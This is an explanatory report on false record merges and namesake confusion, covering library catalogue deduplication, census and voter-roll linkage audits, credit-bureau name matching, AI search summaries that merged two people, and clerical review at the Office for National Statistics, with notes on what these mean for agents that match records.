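Mimeo is an open-source program that compiles a file on a named expert from public sources. Before it collects anything, it runs one web search and has a language model judge whether the name is ambiguous (Kassis, 2026, *MIMEO*). This is meant to avoid combining, for example, an economist and a basketball coach in one profile. If the name is ambiguous and a user is present, the user picks the right person. If no user is present, the program stops and prints the exact setting that would identify the person on the next run. Kassis didn't test whether this step prevents mix-ups, and a single search could easily miss a less famous namesake.

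## Catalogues in operation: merging duplicate records

Libraries have decades of experience with records that wrongly combine two things. Many share a union catalogue, which brings together their catalogues so that a reader can see which libraries hold a book. The largest is WorldCat, which the library cooperative OCLC launched in 1971. By 2020 it had nearly 475 million records.

Duplicates arise because libraries describe the same book in different ways. One library may write the publisher as "Wiley" and another as "John Wiley & Sons, Inc.", or one may leave out the subtitle. Cataloguing rules have also changed, and many electronic records began as paper ones. When OCLC surveyed its users in 1987, they ranked duplicates as the most serious of seven quality problems. To merge two records, OCLC keeps one and deletes the other.

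### What counts as the same book

*Hamlet* is a work. A publisher's annotated text of it is an edition, a batch of that edition printed together is a printing, and the volume on a library's shelf is a copy. A student who wants to read the play may accept any edition, but a scholar checking a page reference needs a particular one.

The Shared Print Partnership's *Matching Algorithms Task Force Report* (2025), by a group of librarians who coordinate which books their libraries keep, rejects a single standard for a good match. A false match does the most harm when a library is deciding what to discard, because it may throw away a scarce book in the belief that another library has the same one. It does less harm in a broad survey of what libraries own. Gold Rush, one of the matching methods in the report, keeps print and electronic versions apart, which suits a library managing its shelves but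 hinders one checking which of its printed books exist online.

An agent can't decide whether two company records match until it knows whether the user means the brand or the legal entity. A customer of Halden Foods may care about the brand, while someone suing the company needs the exact legal entity.

### How OCLC merges records

OCLC began merging records automatically in 1991, with software called Duplicate Detection and Resolution (DDR). DDR compared 14 elements of two book records, such as title, publisher and number of pages, and merged the records if their similarity reached 0.94 out of 1 (Weitz, 2020, *Improving WorldCat quality*). About a dozen warning signs, such as conflicting dates, could block a merge whatever the score. By 2005 the software had removed about 1.6 million duplicates.

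OCLC then built a version for all kinds of material and tested it on about 500,000 records. It merged about 15,000 duplicates, and staff checked every merge. When they found a wrong merge, they separated the records, revised the rules and tested again. The rules became very detailed. For titles alone, the software checks for more than 60 conditions, so that it can treat "&" and "and" as equal but keep "Lane County" apart from "Lake County". Weitz warns that every improvement has a drawback, because a rule that prevents one wrong merge may block correct merges or cause a wrong one elsewhere.

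When the evidence is unclear, DDR leaves the records separate. OCLC tells human cataloguers to do the opposite and use an existing record when in doubt because, according to Weitz, people make better-informed choices than software. But this instruction makes an unsure cataloguer more likely to wrongly attach a new edition to the record of an old one.

In December 2022 OCLC asked cataloguers to help train and check a machine-learning model. Over four and a half months, 336 people labelled more than 34,000 possible duplicates, according to OCLC's *Leveraging machine learning technology as part of ongoing WorldCat quality measures* (2023). Toves, a manager in OCLC's data science group, writes that the labelling tool held 20,000 pairs, so the 34,000 were probably judgments rather than distinct pairs.

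Reviewers agreed on over 95% of the pairs that more than one of them had judged, which shows that they were consistent with one another. This doesn't support Toves's conclusion that the model performed as well as people. The model had proposed the pairs as likely duplicates, so its accuracy depends on how often the reviewers confirmed them, which Toves doesn't report.

OCLC scheduled the model's first run for 19 August 2023, to merge 500,000 pairs of records for print books in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. By early 2025 the model had removed about 5.4 million duplicates. OCLC (2025) reports that DDR removed 273,753 in the same period. A second round of labelling, which OCLC announced in *Identifying duplicate records using machine learning*, covered non-Latin scripts.

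OCLC then extended the model to all formats, languages and scripts, according to *Implementing AI to further scale and accelerate WorldCat de-duplication*. It planned to start on 11 February 2025 with another 500,000 pairs of English print books, the category it had tested most, and to evaluate the results before continuing. James (2026) reports in *Report from the OCLC representative* that the model merged 6,195,872 records between July and December 2025.

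### How many merges are wrong

OCLC's 2023 and 2025 announcements and the posts by Toves and by Rajapatirana (2025, *Scaling de-duplication in WorldCat*) report how many records the model merged and how OCLC checks its work, but they don't give an error rate for these merges.

The count of reversed merges would be only a partial substitute, because OCLC can reverse a wrong merge only if someone notices it. *Bibliographic Records with Multiple OCLC Numbers*, a page by the library consortium Orbis Cascade Alliance, calls the share of merged records that OCLC later separates "fairly small", but the consortium last updated the page in April 2023, before the machine-learning runs.

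The Shared Print Partnership's report provides some independent evidence by comparing five ways of matching records from pairs of libraries. Gold Rush builds a key from parts of the title, date, author, edition and publisher. SCSB requires at least two matches among several control numbers and the first words of the title. MARC-AI is a small neural network that compares descriptions without using control numbers. The other two methods match records by their OCLC numbers. One uses the numbers as they stand, and the other also includes the numbers that OCLC has merged with them.

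The table shows the share of true matches that each method found, followed by the share of its matches that were false.

| Method | Recent English books | Recent books in non-Roman scripts | English books before 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Rush | 91.3%, 0.61% | 46.8%, 0.33% | 76.1%, 10.62% |
| SCSB | 99.3%, 0.97% | 95.0%, 2.57% | 93.6%, 6.13% |
| MARC-AI | 96.5%, 0.45% | 91.7%, 2.82% | 87.2%, 2.67% |
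| OCLC number | 95.1%, 0.10% | 87.2%, 1.59% | 21.9%, 3.52% |
| OCLC number, with merged numbers | 97.8%, 0.18% | 89.0%, 1.56% | 91.2%, 1.72% |

OCLC's merging is useful. For older books, adding the merged numbers raised the share of true matches found from 22% to 91%, because many libraries' records still have outdated numbers. Some of the false matches in the last row may come from libraries putting the wrong OCLC number on a book, rather than from merging. The test also doesn't separate the model's merges from those by DDR or by staff.

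Even a low error rate would produce many wrong merges at this scale. Across the model's first 5.4 million merges, a rate of 0.18% would mean about 9,700 wrong merges, and 1.72% would mean about 93,000.

The reviewers examined only samples of the cases on which the five methods disagreed. They assumed unanimous matches were correct, so they would have missed any error that all five methods shared. The error rates for older books also seem to cover only the disputed cases, since Gold Rush's 34 false matches are 10.6% of 320. If so, these rates overstate the errors among older books as a whole.

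Some of those errors depend on how a duplicate is defined. Of Gold Rush's 34 false matches, 29 involved dates. To be safe, the reviewers usually treated records with different publication and copyright dates as different books. OCLC's guidance doesn't allow a new record when only the date of manufacture or distribution differs. A library that follows that guidance might consider some of these false matches correct.

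### Why a false merge is harder to correct

A missed match leaves both records in the catalogue, where anyone who searches for the book may see them and report a duplicate. After a false match, a search finds one record that looks complete. The merge also combines the library holdings of two different books, so every library that held either one now appears to hold the same book.

In *Unraveling the mysteries of a merge and DDR improvements*, Griffith and Ramsey (2020) describe how OCLC wrongly merged the WorldCat records for the print and online versions of a notice from Washington State's Department of Ecology. The surviving record described the online version and named the print version as a separate item with its own OCLC number, but also listed that number among its own former numbers. A careful cataloguer could spot the contradiction, but only because the online record had mentioned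 the print version before the merge. A merged record for two unrelated companies called Halden Foods would seldom contain such a clue.

OCLC staff could investigate this case because they have a tool that displays both records as they were before the merge. Libraries that had already copied the merged record into their own catalogues have less information. The Orbis Cascade Alliance notes that a restored record shows no sign of the merge or its reversal, and that OCLC publishes no list of reversals. Some of its members therefore search for books whose physical format conflicts with the catalogue record. Correcting the catalogue does not recover a book that a library has already discarded because of a false match.

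Users of FamilySearch, a genealogy website with a shared family tree, describe similar difficulties. In *Reversing a merger when there is no record of the original merger*, NCVAresearch (2023) reports that someone had merged Samuel Marshall of Virginia with John Francis Marshall of Massachusetts. The two men's sources were mixed together, and the user could find no entry for the merge in Samuel's list of changes. In *Recovering Old Change information to a current profile*, Mitchell (2025) found that merging an old profile into a newer one had removed nine years of changes from the surviving profile's history. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

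An "unmerge" button may not solve the problem. Technolutions, which makes admissions software for universities, warns customers that its button does not simply undo a merge. The button creates a new record and moves into it whatever came from the old one and still exists. Staff must then compare both records with a snapshot from before the merge and repair the differences by hand. They must also decide which person each addition made after the merge concerns, and there are more of these decisions the longer a false merge goes unnoticed.

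### Safeguards

OCLC's simplest precaution is to exempt records that software can't reliably tell apart. DDR skips everything published before 1830, as well as photographs, maps from before 1901, and catalogues of art and rare book sales. It also skips any record that uses one of 32 sets of rules for describing rare or archival material, which Weitz lists in *Additional description convention source codes exempted from DDR*. Rajapatirana writes that OCLC keeps rare materials out of its machine-learning merges too. An agent's developer could similarly require a person to approve any merge of two records for people with a very common name.

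Cataloguers can also protect a record by stating what makes the book distinct, such as its edition. OCLC's *Defending Differences from Duplicate Detection* (2016) calls this "cataloging defensively" and argues that protecting distinct records matters as much as removing duplicates. OCLC was still teaching the practice in May 2026, in a session on common concerns about merging (*Merge maze*, 2026). The practice helps only with records that someone has the time and knowledge to improve.

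Logs and old identifiers make reversal easier. A merged WorldCat record keeps the numbers of the records it replaced, so a library with an old number can still find the surviving record. But after a false merge, the old number leads to the wrong book. Identifiers for groups of records are even less stable. SCSB assigns new ones whenever a record joins or leaves a group, and Gold Rush's keys change when its developers revise the method. The Partnership therefore advises libraries not to use them as permanent identifiers.

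A safer design gives each original record a permanent identifier and stores the matches separately. Project ReShare, which develops software for lending between libraries, adopted this approach after finding that merges were slow and hard to undo. Its software groups records into clusters without altering them. One record can belong to a cluster of editions for lending and a different cluster for digitisation, so no one has to choose a single definition of "the same book". An early version that merged records took almost six months to load 80 million of them, while the new one took a few days.

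### Literature reviews, products and authors

Researchers who review the literature on a medical treatment search several databases and must remove duplicate records before reading the papers. They will probably notice a missed duplicate when they screen the papers, but they may never again see a distinct study that they removed by mistake. *BibDedupe* (Wagner, 2024) therefore presents a program designed to make no false matches, even if it misses some duplicates.

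Duplicates are hard to identify by title, because the titles of two distinct papers may differ only in "part 1" and "part 2", or in "cats" and "rats". Wagner wrote rules that give heavy weight to such words. The program also doesn't treat a shared DOI, the standard identifier for papers, as proof of a duplicate, or different DOIs as proof of distinct papers.

On 10 datasets with about 160,000 records, BibDedupe made no false matches and missed 229 duplicates. ASReview, another program, made 5,617 false matches and missed 5,346 duplicates. About 16% of the records it removed as duplicates were distinct papers. A third program, ASySD, made 53 false matches, but its counts cover only about half as many records. Wagner revised BibDedupe more than 3,000 times using these same datasets. Its result therefore shows that rules can fit a large known collection without false matches, but doesn't show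 that they would make none on a new collection.

Product catalogues also contain near-identical pairs, such as two phones that differ only in storage. In the *BEACON* tests, matchers made more errors as difficult product pairs became more common. This suggests that a matcher with a low error rate on an ordinary catalogue may have a higher one on variants of the same model.

Chinese authors pose a different problem, because databases often discard the information that distinguishes them. The 100 most common Chinese surnames cover about 87% of the population, and international databases usually write names in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling, so several different Chinese names become "Wang Wei". *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 65,241 physics papers with 81,177 distinct author names in Chinese characters. Converting the names to Pinyin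 reduced the number of distinct names to 68,601.

She and colleagues treated two authors with the same name as one person if they shared a co-author, had similar affiliations, wrote similar papers or cited each other. On 80 hand-labelled pairs, the method had an F1 of 0.89 with Chinese characters and 0.88 with Pinyin. They conclude that it works about equally well in both scripts.

But the 80 pairs all came from authors whose names were identical in Chinese characters, so the test left out the cases that Pinyin makes harder, where names differ in characters but match in Pinyin. In the full results, the method found 106,411 people using characters but only 99,222 using Pinyin, from the same papers. Some of the missing 7,189 are probably people with different Chinese names whom the method merged because they shared an institution or colleagues.

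### Errors that agents inherit

An agent that consults a catalogue inherits the catalogue's false merges. If it looks up a merged author entry, such as the one for "Chen, Long" in OpenAlex, it can't recover the separate authors from the entry's totals and would have to go back to the individual papers.

Some agents also build catalogues. In graph-based retrieval, a language model extracts entities and relations from a collection of documents and adds them to a knowledge graph, which stores entities as nodes and the relations between them as links. The agent later uses the graph to answer questions. Agents that build long-term memories from conversations or web pages do something similar, and must decide whether a new fact concerns someone they already have on file.

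*Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two widely used systems, LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG, combine entities by simple string matching. This misses duplicates such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models". It can also merge different entities that share a name. If one page describes the Halden Foods in Leeds and another describes the dissolved firm in Bristol, a program that merges identical names will put both descriptions in one node.

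Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce the missed matches. Their method, DEG-RAG, gives each entity an embedding based on its description and merges the most similar ones until about 40% of the entities are gone. It also removes relations that a language model rates as unreliable. They tested it with four retrieval systems on four collections of documents, and used a language model to compare answers from the original and reduced graphs. In the overall ratings, answers from the reduced graph won 50.0% to 58.4% of the comparisons. On two of the collections, results stayed about as good as with the original graph even after the method merged 70% of the entities.

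Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that graph-based retrieval can tolerate some over-merging. Their test is weak evidence about namesakes, because the judge rated answers for comprehensiveness, diversity, helpfulness, and overall quality. An answer that mixed facts about two companies could score well on comprehensiveness and diversity, since it would contain more facts and more varied ones. Random merging did produce worse answers, so the ratings do reflect some bad merges. A test of the harm to namesakes would need questions about entities that share a name, with a record of which facts belong to which entity.

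The merging step also makes errors hard to reverse. DEG-RAG picks one entity at random to represent the group, adds the other descriptions to it and redirects their relations to it. If the combined description becomes too long, a summary replaces it. A summary of the two Halden Foods companies might describe a single company with premises in Leeds and Bristol that dissolved last year. Every later answer about either firm would then rely on that description and, as Han and colleagues' experiments suggest, more of the wrong company's records could be matched to it.

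Zheng and colleagues also tried keeping the entities separate and linking them as synonyms. This preserves the original records, as Project ReShare's clusters do, but full merging often gave better-rated answers, which they attribute to shorter paths through the graph. A developer could get some of both benefits by building the merged graph as a temporary copy. If the underlying store keeps every fact with its source page, someone who discovers the false link can remove it and rebuild the copy. Without those sources, even someone who knows there are two companies may be unable to tell which one dissolved.

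## Audits and case reports: people and firms mistaken for namesakes

OCLC has not published an error rate for its merges, but economists have measured one for software that links records of people. To study how incomes changed between generations, researchers try to find the same person in several old American records. Those records contain no identifying number, so the software matches people by name, age and state of birth. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) tested four widely used methods, two of them in two versions.

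Their largest test involved searching the 1940 census for 42,869 boys with birth certificates from Ohio and North Carolina. Trained reviewers had already linked the boys by hand. When a program chose a different link, two reviewers compared it with the hand-made link and other close candidates, without knowing where each came from. Bailey and colleagues counted the program's link as false only if it was rejected in this review.

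| Method | Boys linked | Links judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names only, closest age | 28% | 25% |
| Common names too, closest age | 42% | 32% |
| Statistical model trained on Iowa records | 52% | 34% |
| The same model trained on these records | 52% | 29% |
| Probabilities from the EM algorithm, strict cutoffs | 28% | 15% |
| The same probabilities, looser cutoffs | 46% | 37% |
| Linking by hand | 45% | 4% |

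Like Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate, the two EM versions accept a link only if its estimated probability is high enough and far enough above the runner-up's. Even with strict cutoffs, about one link in seven was false. Loosening the cutoffs linked another 18% of the boys, but the rates in the table imply that about seven in ten of the extra links were wrong.

Because reviewers also make mistakes, Bailey and colleagues repeated the test on artificial data with known answers. They removed 15% of the boys, added typical errors to the names and ages of the rest, and mixed them with boys born in neighbouring states, who could not be correct matches. Between 11% and 33% of the programs' links were false. In a third test, on Union Army veterans whom genealogists had traced through pension files and obituaries, 10% to 24% were false. Every veteran in that test had a census record to find, which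 probably made false matches less likely.

Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that several automated methods had false-match rates below 5%. Some of them had developed methods that Bailey and colleagues tested, so they had a stake in the result but also knew well how to set the cutoffs. The two papers agree that stricter methods make fewer false matches but also find fewer true ones. They disagree about how low the error rate can go. Bailey and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other data.

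When both records gave a middle initial and the initials conflicted, at least 87% of the links were false. Dropping these links cut the false share for the uncommon-name method from 25% to 20%, while the share of boys it linked fell only from 28% to 26%. The phonetic code Soundex, which gives "Meyer" and "Moore" the same code, raised the false share by an average of 36% compared with the original spellings and reduced the number of correct links. In one example, accepting only links on which two methods agreed lowered the false share to 10%, so the methods still shared some errors.

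### Why the errors don't average out

False matches usually don't cancel out in a large sample the way random errors in opposite directions tend to. Bailey and colleagues showed this by estimating how strongly a son's income depended on his father's. In the hand-linked data the elasticity was 0.24, so if a father's income was 10% higher, his son's was about 2.4% higher on average.

A false match pairs a father with a stranger. If the stranger's income has nothing to do with the father's, and the false and true pairs otherwise have similar incomes, then

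estimated elasticity = (1 − f) × true elasticity,

where f is the share of false links. With f at 0.2, the estimate falls from 0.24 to 0.19. Doubling the sample doubles the false pairs along with the true ones, so the estimate stays at 0.19 and its margin of error shrinks. The researcher becomes more certain of the wrong number.

The effect of false links on the estimate depended on how closely the wrong men resembled the right ones in income. In a version of the uncommon-name method that used the original spellings, 20% of the links were false, yet the elasticity estimate was within 0.01 of the hand-linked one. The false pairs had an elasticity of 0.15, so the wrong men's incomes resembled those of the right men. At the other extreme, one method used every man who tied on name, age and state of birth and weighted them equally. When it included common names and Soundex codes, 69% of its links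 were false and its estimate was 0.11.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the false links, all the methods gave an elasticity of about 0.23. Even the strict EM version, which made the fewest false matches, gave an elasticity 20% too low, partly because the boys it linked were not typical of the rest. The published article reports that linking problems lowered the estimate by up to 29% across the main methods, whereas the authors' manuscript gives 20%.

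False matches were more common among boys whose parents had short names, which in these records tend to go with lower incomes. Other patterns differed between methods. Boys with many siblings were more likely to get a false link from one program and less likely from another, so a researcher can't apply a standard correction.

An agent that matched a thousand suppliers to insolvency notices by name would have the same problem. If it tested whether suppliers that deliver late are more likely to fail, notices about namesakes would make the failure rates of late and punctual suppliers look more similar than they are, even if it checked ten thousand suppliers.

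### Voters with the same name and birthday

Election officials have used name matches to decide whether people should stay on the voter roll. The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of American states, compared its members' rolls to find people registered twice. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million that shared a first name, last name and date of birth with a registration in another participating state.

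In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) determined how many of these matches were false by comparing the last four digits of each voter's social security number, which the matching rule did not use. Two different people have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits. The researchers asked every participating state for its 2012 data, but only Iowa could supply what they needed. Its list contained 100,140 pairs of registrations, and in 34,900 of them both registrations included the digits.

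| Pairs in Iowa's 2012 list | Same digits | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with known digits | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older registration used to vote | 2,542 | 1,678 |

About 26% of the pairs that could be checked were two different people. Among pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, the figure was 99.5%. The matching rule was the same, but selecting pairs with two votes excludes most of the true matches, because someone with two registrations has usually moved house and votes only once, while two namesakes can each vote. An official who looked for fraud among these pairs would therefore be investigating almost entirely innocent people.

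Indiana instructed its local registrars to cancel the older registration when the name and date of birth matched one in another state. Goel and colleagues estimate from Iowa data that such a policy could impede more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. That estimate counts only the 2,542 pairs in which the last four Social Security digits also agreed, so it reflects the risk of cancelling the registration that a correctly matched voter still uses. This can happen because some states record when a voter first registered and others when the record last changed, so the registration in use may have the older date. Cancelling on name and birth date alone could also have affected up to 3,154 votes by people whose namesake was registered elsewhere.

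Two voters with the same name can share a full date of birth by chance, though the rule may have appeared safe because a full date of birth seems distinctive. Among 100 voters with the same name and birth year, there are 4,950 pairs, and about 14 of them will share a birthday. Goel and colleagues applied this reasoning to about 104 million records of votes cast in 2012. They found 763,133 pairs with the same name and date of birth, and estimated that only 21,724 were double votes.

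Names and birthdays also depend on each other. Women called June are often born in June, and most first names go in and out of fashion. An earlier method that treated names as equally common in every birth year would have estimated about 200,000 double votes in the same data. The dependence problem described earlier would thus have inflated the number of alleged double votes about ninefold.

Even the lower estimate probably includes people who voted once. Goel and colleagues give the example of Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator. In 2016 local television news reported that he had voted in two states in 2004, but it was his mother who had signed the South Carolina poll book, beside his old registration instead of her own. If officials wrongly marked 1.3% of registrations in this way, such errors would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When the researchers compared Philadelphia's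 poll books with its electronic records for 2010, they found that about 1% of registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file.

### Credit files and sanctions lists

TransUnion, a large American credit bureau, used even less information. It sold lenders a service called Name Screen, which compared customers with the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people under sanctions. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the service compared only first and last names, and if they matched, it marked the customer's credit report as a "potential match". *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the service ignored birth dates, social security numbers and middle initials. Thousands of Americans share a name with somebody on the list, and very few people on the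 list apply for American car loans, so almost any match on name alone was likely to be false.

In 2011, a Nissan dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit, and he found out that TransUnion had put a false terrorist alert on his file. TransUnion had not told consumers about these alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021). Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 members of the group to third parties, according to ConstitutionUS's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the other 6,332, whose false alerts no lender had seen, had not suffered the kind of harm that lets a person sue for damages in federal court.

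The 8,185 people were members of a lawsuit, not a sample of credit files, so their number is not an error rate.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". In an advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, concluded that matching by name alone does not meet that standard. The CFPB also warned that mistaken identity was more likely among Hispanic, Black and Asian people, whose surnames are less varied, according to Orrick's *CFPB affirms name-only matching practices violate FCRA* (2021).

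The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, saying it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. The Act remains in force, and the CFPB's director (2021) had said the opinion was nothing new, because courts had repeatedly ruled that name matching alone breaks the law. But Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the CFPB largely suspended new rules and enforcement on credit reporting in 2025, a year of record consumer complaints about credit reporting. Those complaints cover every kind of credit-reporting problem, so they don't show that mistaken identity became more common.

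### AI summaries that join two people

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who runs an aviation education business under the name "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the Portland Seven, a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. In 2023 the veteran found that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, described the two men as one person. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* quotes Bing's summary, which introduced "Jeffrey Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor" and then said that Battle had been sentenced to eighteen years in prison for seditious conspiracy.

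Each half of the summary was true of one of the two men. The summary gave the professor the convicted man's spelling of their first name, which removed the most visible difference between them. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, knew of no other website that connected the two. The Munich court made a similar finding about Google's summary of Verlagshaus24.

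Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023, seeking $25 million and removal of the false information. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* cites the suit as one of the few reported defamation cases about AI. Most of these cases have settled or are still in progress, so they have produced little law on who is responsible when software treats two people as one.

The match was weaker still in the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, where the reports mention only a shared last name. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of MacIsaac's concerts after reading a Google AI Overview that falsely said he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary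 had blended MacIsaac's biography with that of another man, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador.

A Google spokesperson told Global News that when its summaries "misinterpret web content or miss some context", the company uses those cases to improve its systems. MacIsaac said Google had apologised (Lethbridge Herald, 2025), and the First Nation apologised publicly. In February 2026 MacIsaac nevertheless sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million, arguing that AI Overviews had a defective design. MacIsaac also told CKOM about being afraid to go on stage because of the label.

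Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July 2026. The notice gave no reason, and neither side answered questions. No court had tested the claims, so the end of the case does not show whether Google was liable or had settled.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

These cases, together with those of the Munich publisher and the Ontario bakery, show that AI summaries do attach one party's record to another and that people act on the result. The error rate can't be calculated from the published reports, which include neither the number of summaries that Google and Microsoft displayed about people and firms with shared names nor the number that were wrong. All four cases concern text that a person read, so they provide no direct evidence about agents that act on accounts or send messages themselves.

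The way the errors came to light makes the count of known cases even less useful. A car dealer told Ramirez about the alert, the First Nation confronted MacIsaac with the summary, and customers asked the bakery's owner about closing. Each could object because somebody mentioned the false information. A landlord who reads a similar summary may choose another tenant, and the applicant will never learn why. If an agent compiled the landlord's shortlist, the landlord might not know either. A false match that benefits someone, such as a clean record attached to a person with convictions, is even less likely to prompt a complaint.

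Bailey et al. and Goel et al. could measure error rates because they checked matches that nobody had questioned against evidence that the matching rule had not used. An agent's developer could do the same with a random sample of completed tasks, for instance by comparing the registration number of each company the agent chose with the number on the user's own invoice. Such a check would not settle every case, as in Iowa's list, where 65% of the pairs lacked the digits needed to tell whether they were one voter or two.

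## Human review studies: how well clerks catch false matches

When a developer has no invoice or registration number to check an agent's match against, a person has to compare the records and judge whether they refer to the same entity. Statistics offices have done this clerical review for decades, and the 2021 Census of England and Wales is one of the best documented cases. After the census, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a separate survey in a sample of areas to find out how many people the census had missed. It then had to determine which people appeared in both the census and the survey.

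If the census counts 900 people in an area, the survey finds 800, and 720 appear in both, then the census reached 90% of the people in the survey, so the area's population is about 1,000. A false match makes this estimate too low, and a missed match makes it too high. ONS therefore required at least 99.90% of its matches to be correct and wanted to find at least 99.75% of the true ones.

### How the census clerks worked

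*Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales* (ONS, 2022) describes a process in which software first applied 35 matching rules. One rule accepted a pair of records if the forename, surname, date of birth, sex and postcode all agreed. Other rules allowed for some errors. The software tested every record against every rule, even after finding a match, to detect cases where one census record fitted two people in the survey.

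The software also scored pairs by Fellegi and Sunter's method. It accepted most pairs that satisfied a rule, but sent a pair to a clerk if either record had another strong candidate, or if the pair satisfied only one of three less reliable rules. Clerks also decided whether to accept high-scoring pairs that satisfied no rule. ONS never accepted a pair on its score alone, because even the highest-scoring pairs included a few false matches.

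The team of 50 clerks included nine experts and four supervisors. A clerk saw the two records on one screen and could open more details, such as earlier addresses, occupation, the other people in the household and an image of the paper form. Each pair went through the system twice, and a third decision settled any disagreement. Clerks could refer hard cases to an expert. Experts also rechecked about 15% of the matches that clerks made and could overturn a mistaken match, after which the clerk received more training. Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census*, planned closer checks on new clerks until an expert was satisfied with their accuracy.

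Clerks then looked at matched households in which somebody was still unmatched. A child whose name and date of birth both contained errors might be hard to find except by looking in the household of the matched parents. For everyone still unmatched, the software listed the 15 most likely census records, and the clerk chose one or decided that none was right. The list combined the best candidates from two scoring methods because this found more true matches than 15 candidates from either method alone.

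Clerks searched the whole census freely for only a sample of the remaining people, to estimate how many matches the process had missed. Tomlin and Edwards (2022) explain in *2021 Census to Census Coverage Survey Matching Results* that listing candidates replaced most open searching with the simpler task of deciding whether two records match.

### How accurate the census matching was

The software matched 93% of the people in the survey automatically, up from 70% in 2011. These automatic matches made up 95% of all matches. ONS had clerks review samples of both the automatic matches and the matches clerks had made, to estimate how many were false.

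| | Matches made | Matches sampled | False matches in the sample | Estimated false matches in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 425,859 | 20,000 | 1 | 21 |
| Clerical | 22,527 | 2,000 | 13 | 146 |

An estimated 167 or so of the 448,386 matches were false, a precision of about 99.96%. Clerks made 5% of the matches but 87% of the estimated false ones, because they received the cases that the software couldn't settle. Software alone would not have met the targets. On the 2011 data, ONS's improved software found 90% of the true matches, and lowering the threshold to find more let in too many false ones. The clerks' matches also included more people from areas where the census response was poor, so leaving those matches out would have biased the results.

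To estimate recall, clerks searched the census for 800 of the 12,221 people who were still unmatched and found 12 of them. This implies about 184 missed matches in total, for a recall of 99.96%. A separate check linked some people through their National Health Service numbers. The original process had missed three of the 5,528 matches found this way.

ONS does not report a similar outside check on precision. The reviewers judged the sampled matches using the same kinds of details as the first clerks, so the estimate would not include false matches between people whom those details could not distinguish. Such cases were probably rare, because the census and the survey both recorded many details about each person and few people had moved between the two. In 2011, more than 98% of matched people had the same postcode in both.

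### Records with less information

ONS's *Quality issues related to linkage of administrative data* warns that clerical review is less accurate for administrative data, such as health and school records. It gives the invented example of a married man called Johnathan Smith-Jones in the census and a divorced man called John Smith in the survey. They have different addresses, and their birth dates are a year apart. But both lived at the same address a year earlier, and each has a ten-year-old called Fred in the household, so a clerk can conclude that they are one man who has divorced. Health, school and university records would not mention the divorce or the child, so a clerk who had only those records couldn't rule out that they were two men with similar names.

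Clerks' matches were less accurate when ONS linked the census and the survey to an index built from such administrative records. Between 92.2% and 95.6% of their matches were correct, compared with 99.35% when they linked the census to the survey, so the share of false matches was seven to twelve times as high. ONS gives a range because reviewers were unsure about some pairs, and it expects more uncertainty when neither side of a match comes from a census or survey. Someone who reviews an agent's choice of company using only a name, a city and a sector has even less information.

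Reviewers with limited information also disagree more. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who each approved 95% of pairs at random would still agree about 90% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several reviewers, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If P is 80% and Pₑ is 50%, kappa is 0.6.

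In *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy*, Boyd, Guiver and colleagues had seven people review the same pairs of invented records, which contained only names, sex, date of birth and address. The reviewers' agreement (kappa) was 0.601, which researchers usually describe as good. Because the records were invented, Boyd and colleagues knew which pairs were true matches. All seven reviewers accepted too few of the true matches among low-scoring pairs, so their estimates of recall were slightly too high. A set of automatic rules based on one reviewer's decisions had the same bias. The reviewers could see each pair's score, which may have discouraged them from accepting low-scoring pairs, but they also complained that they had too few details to judge.

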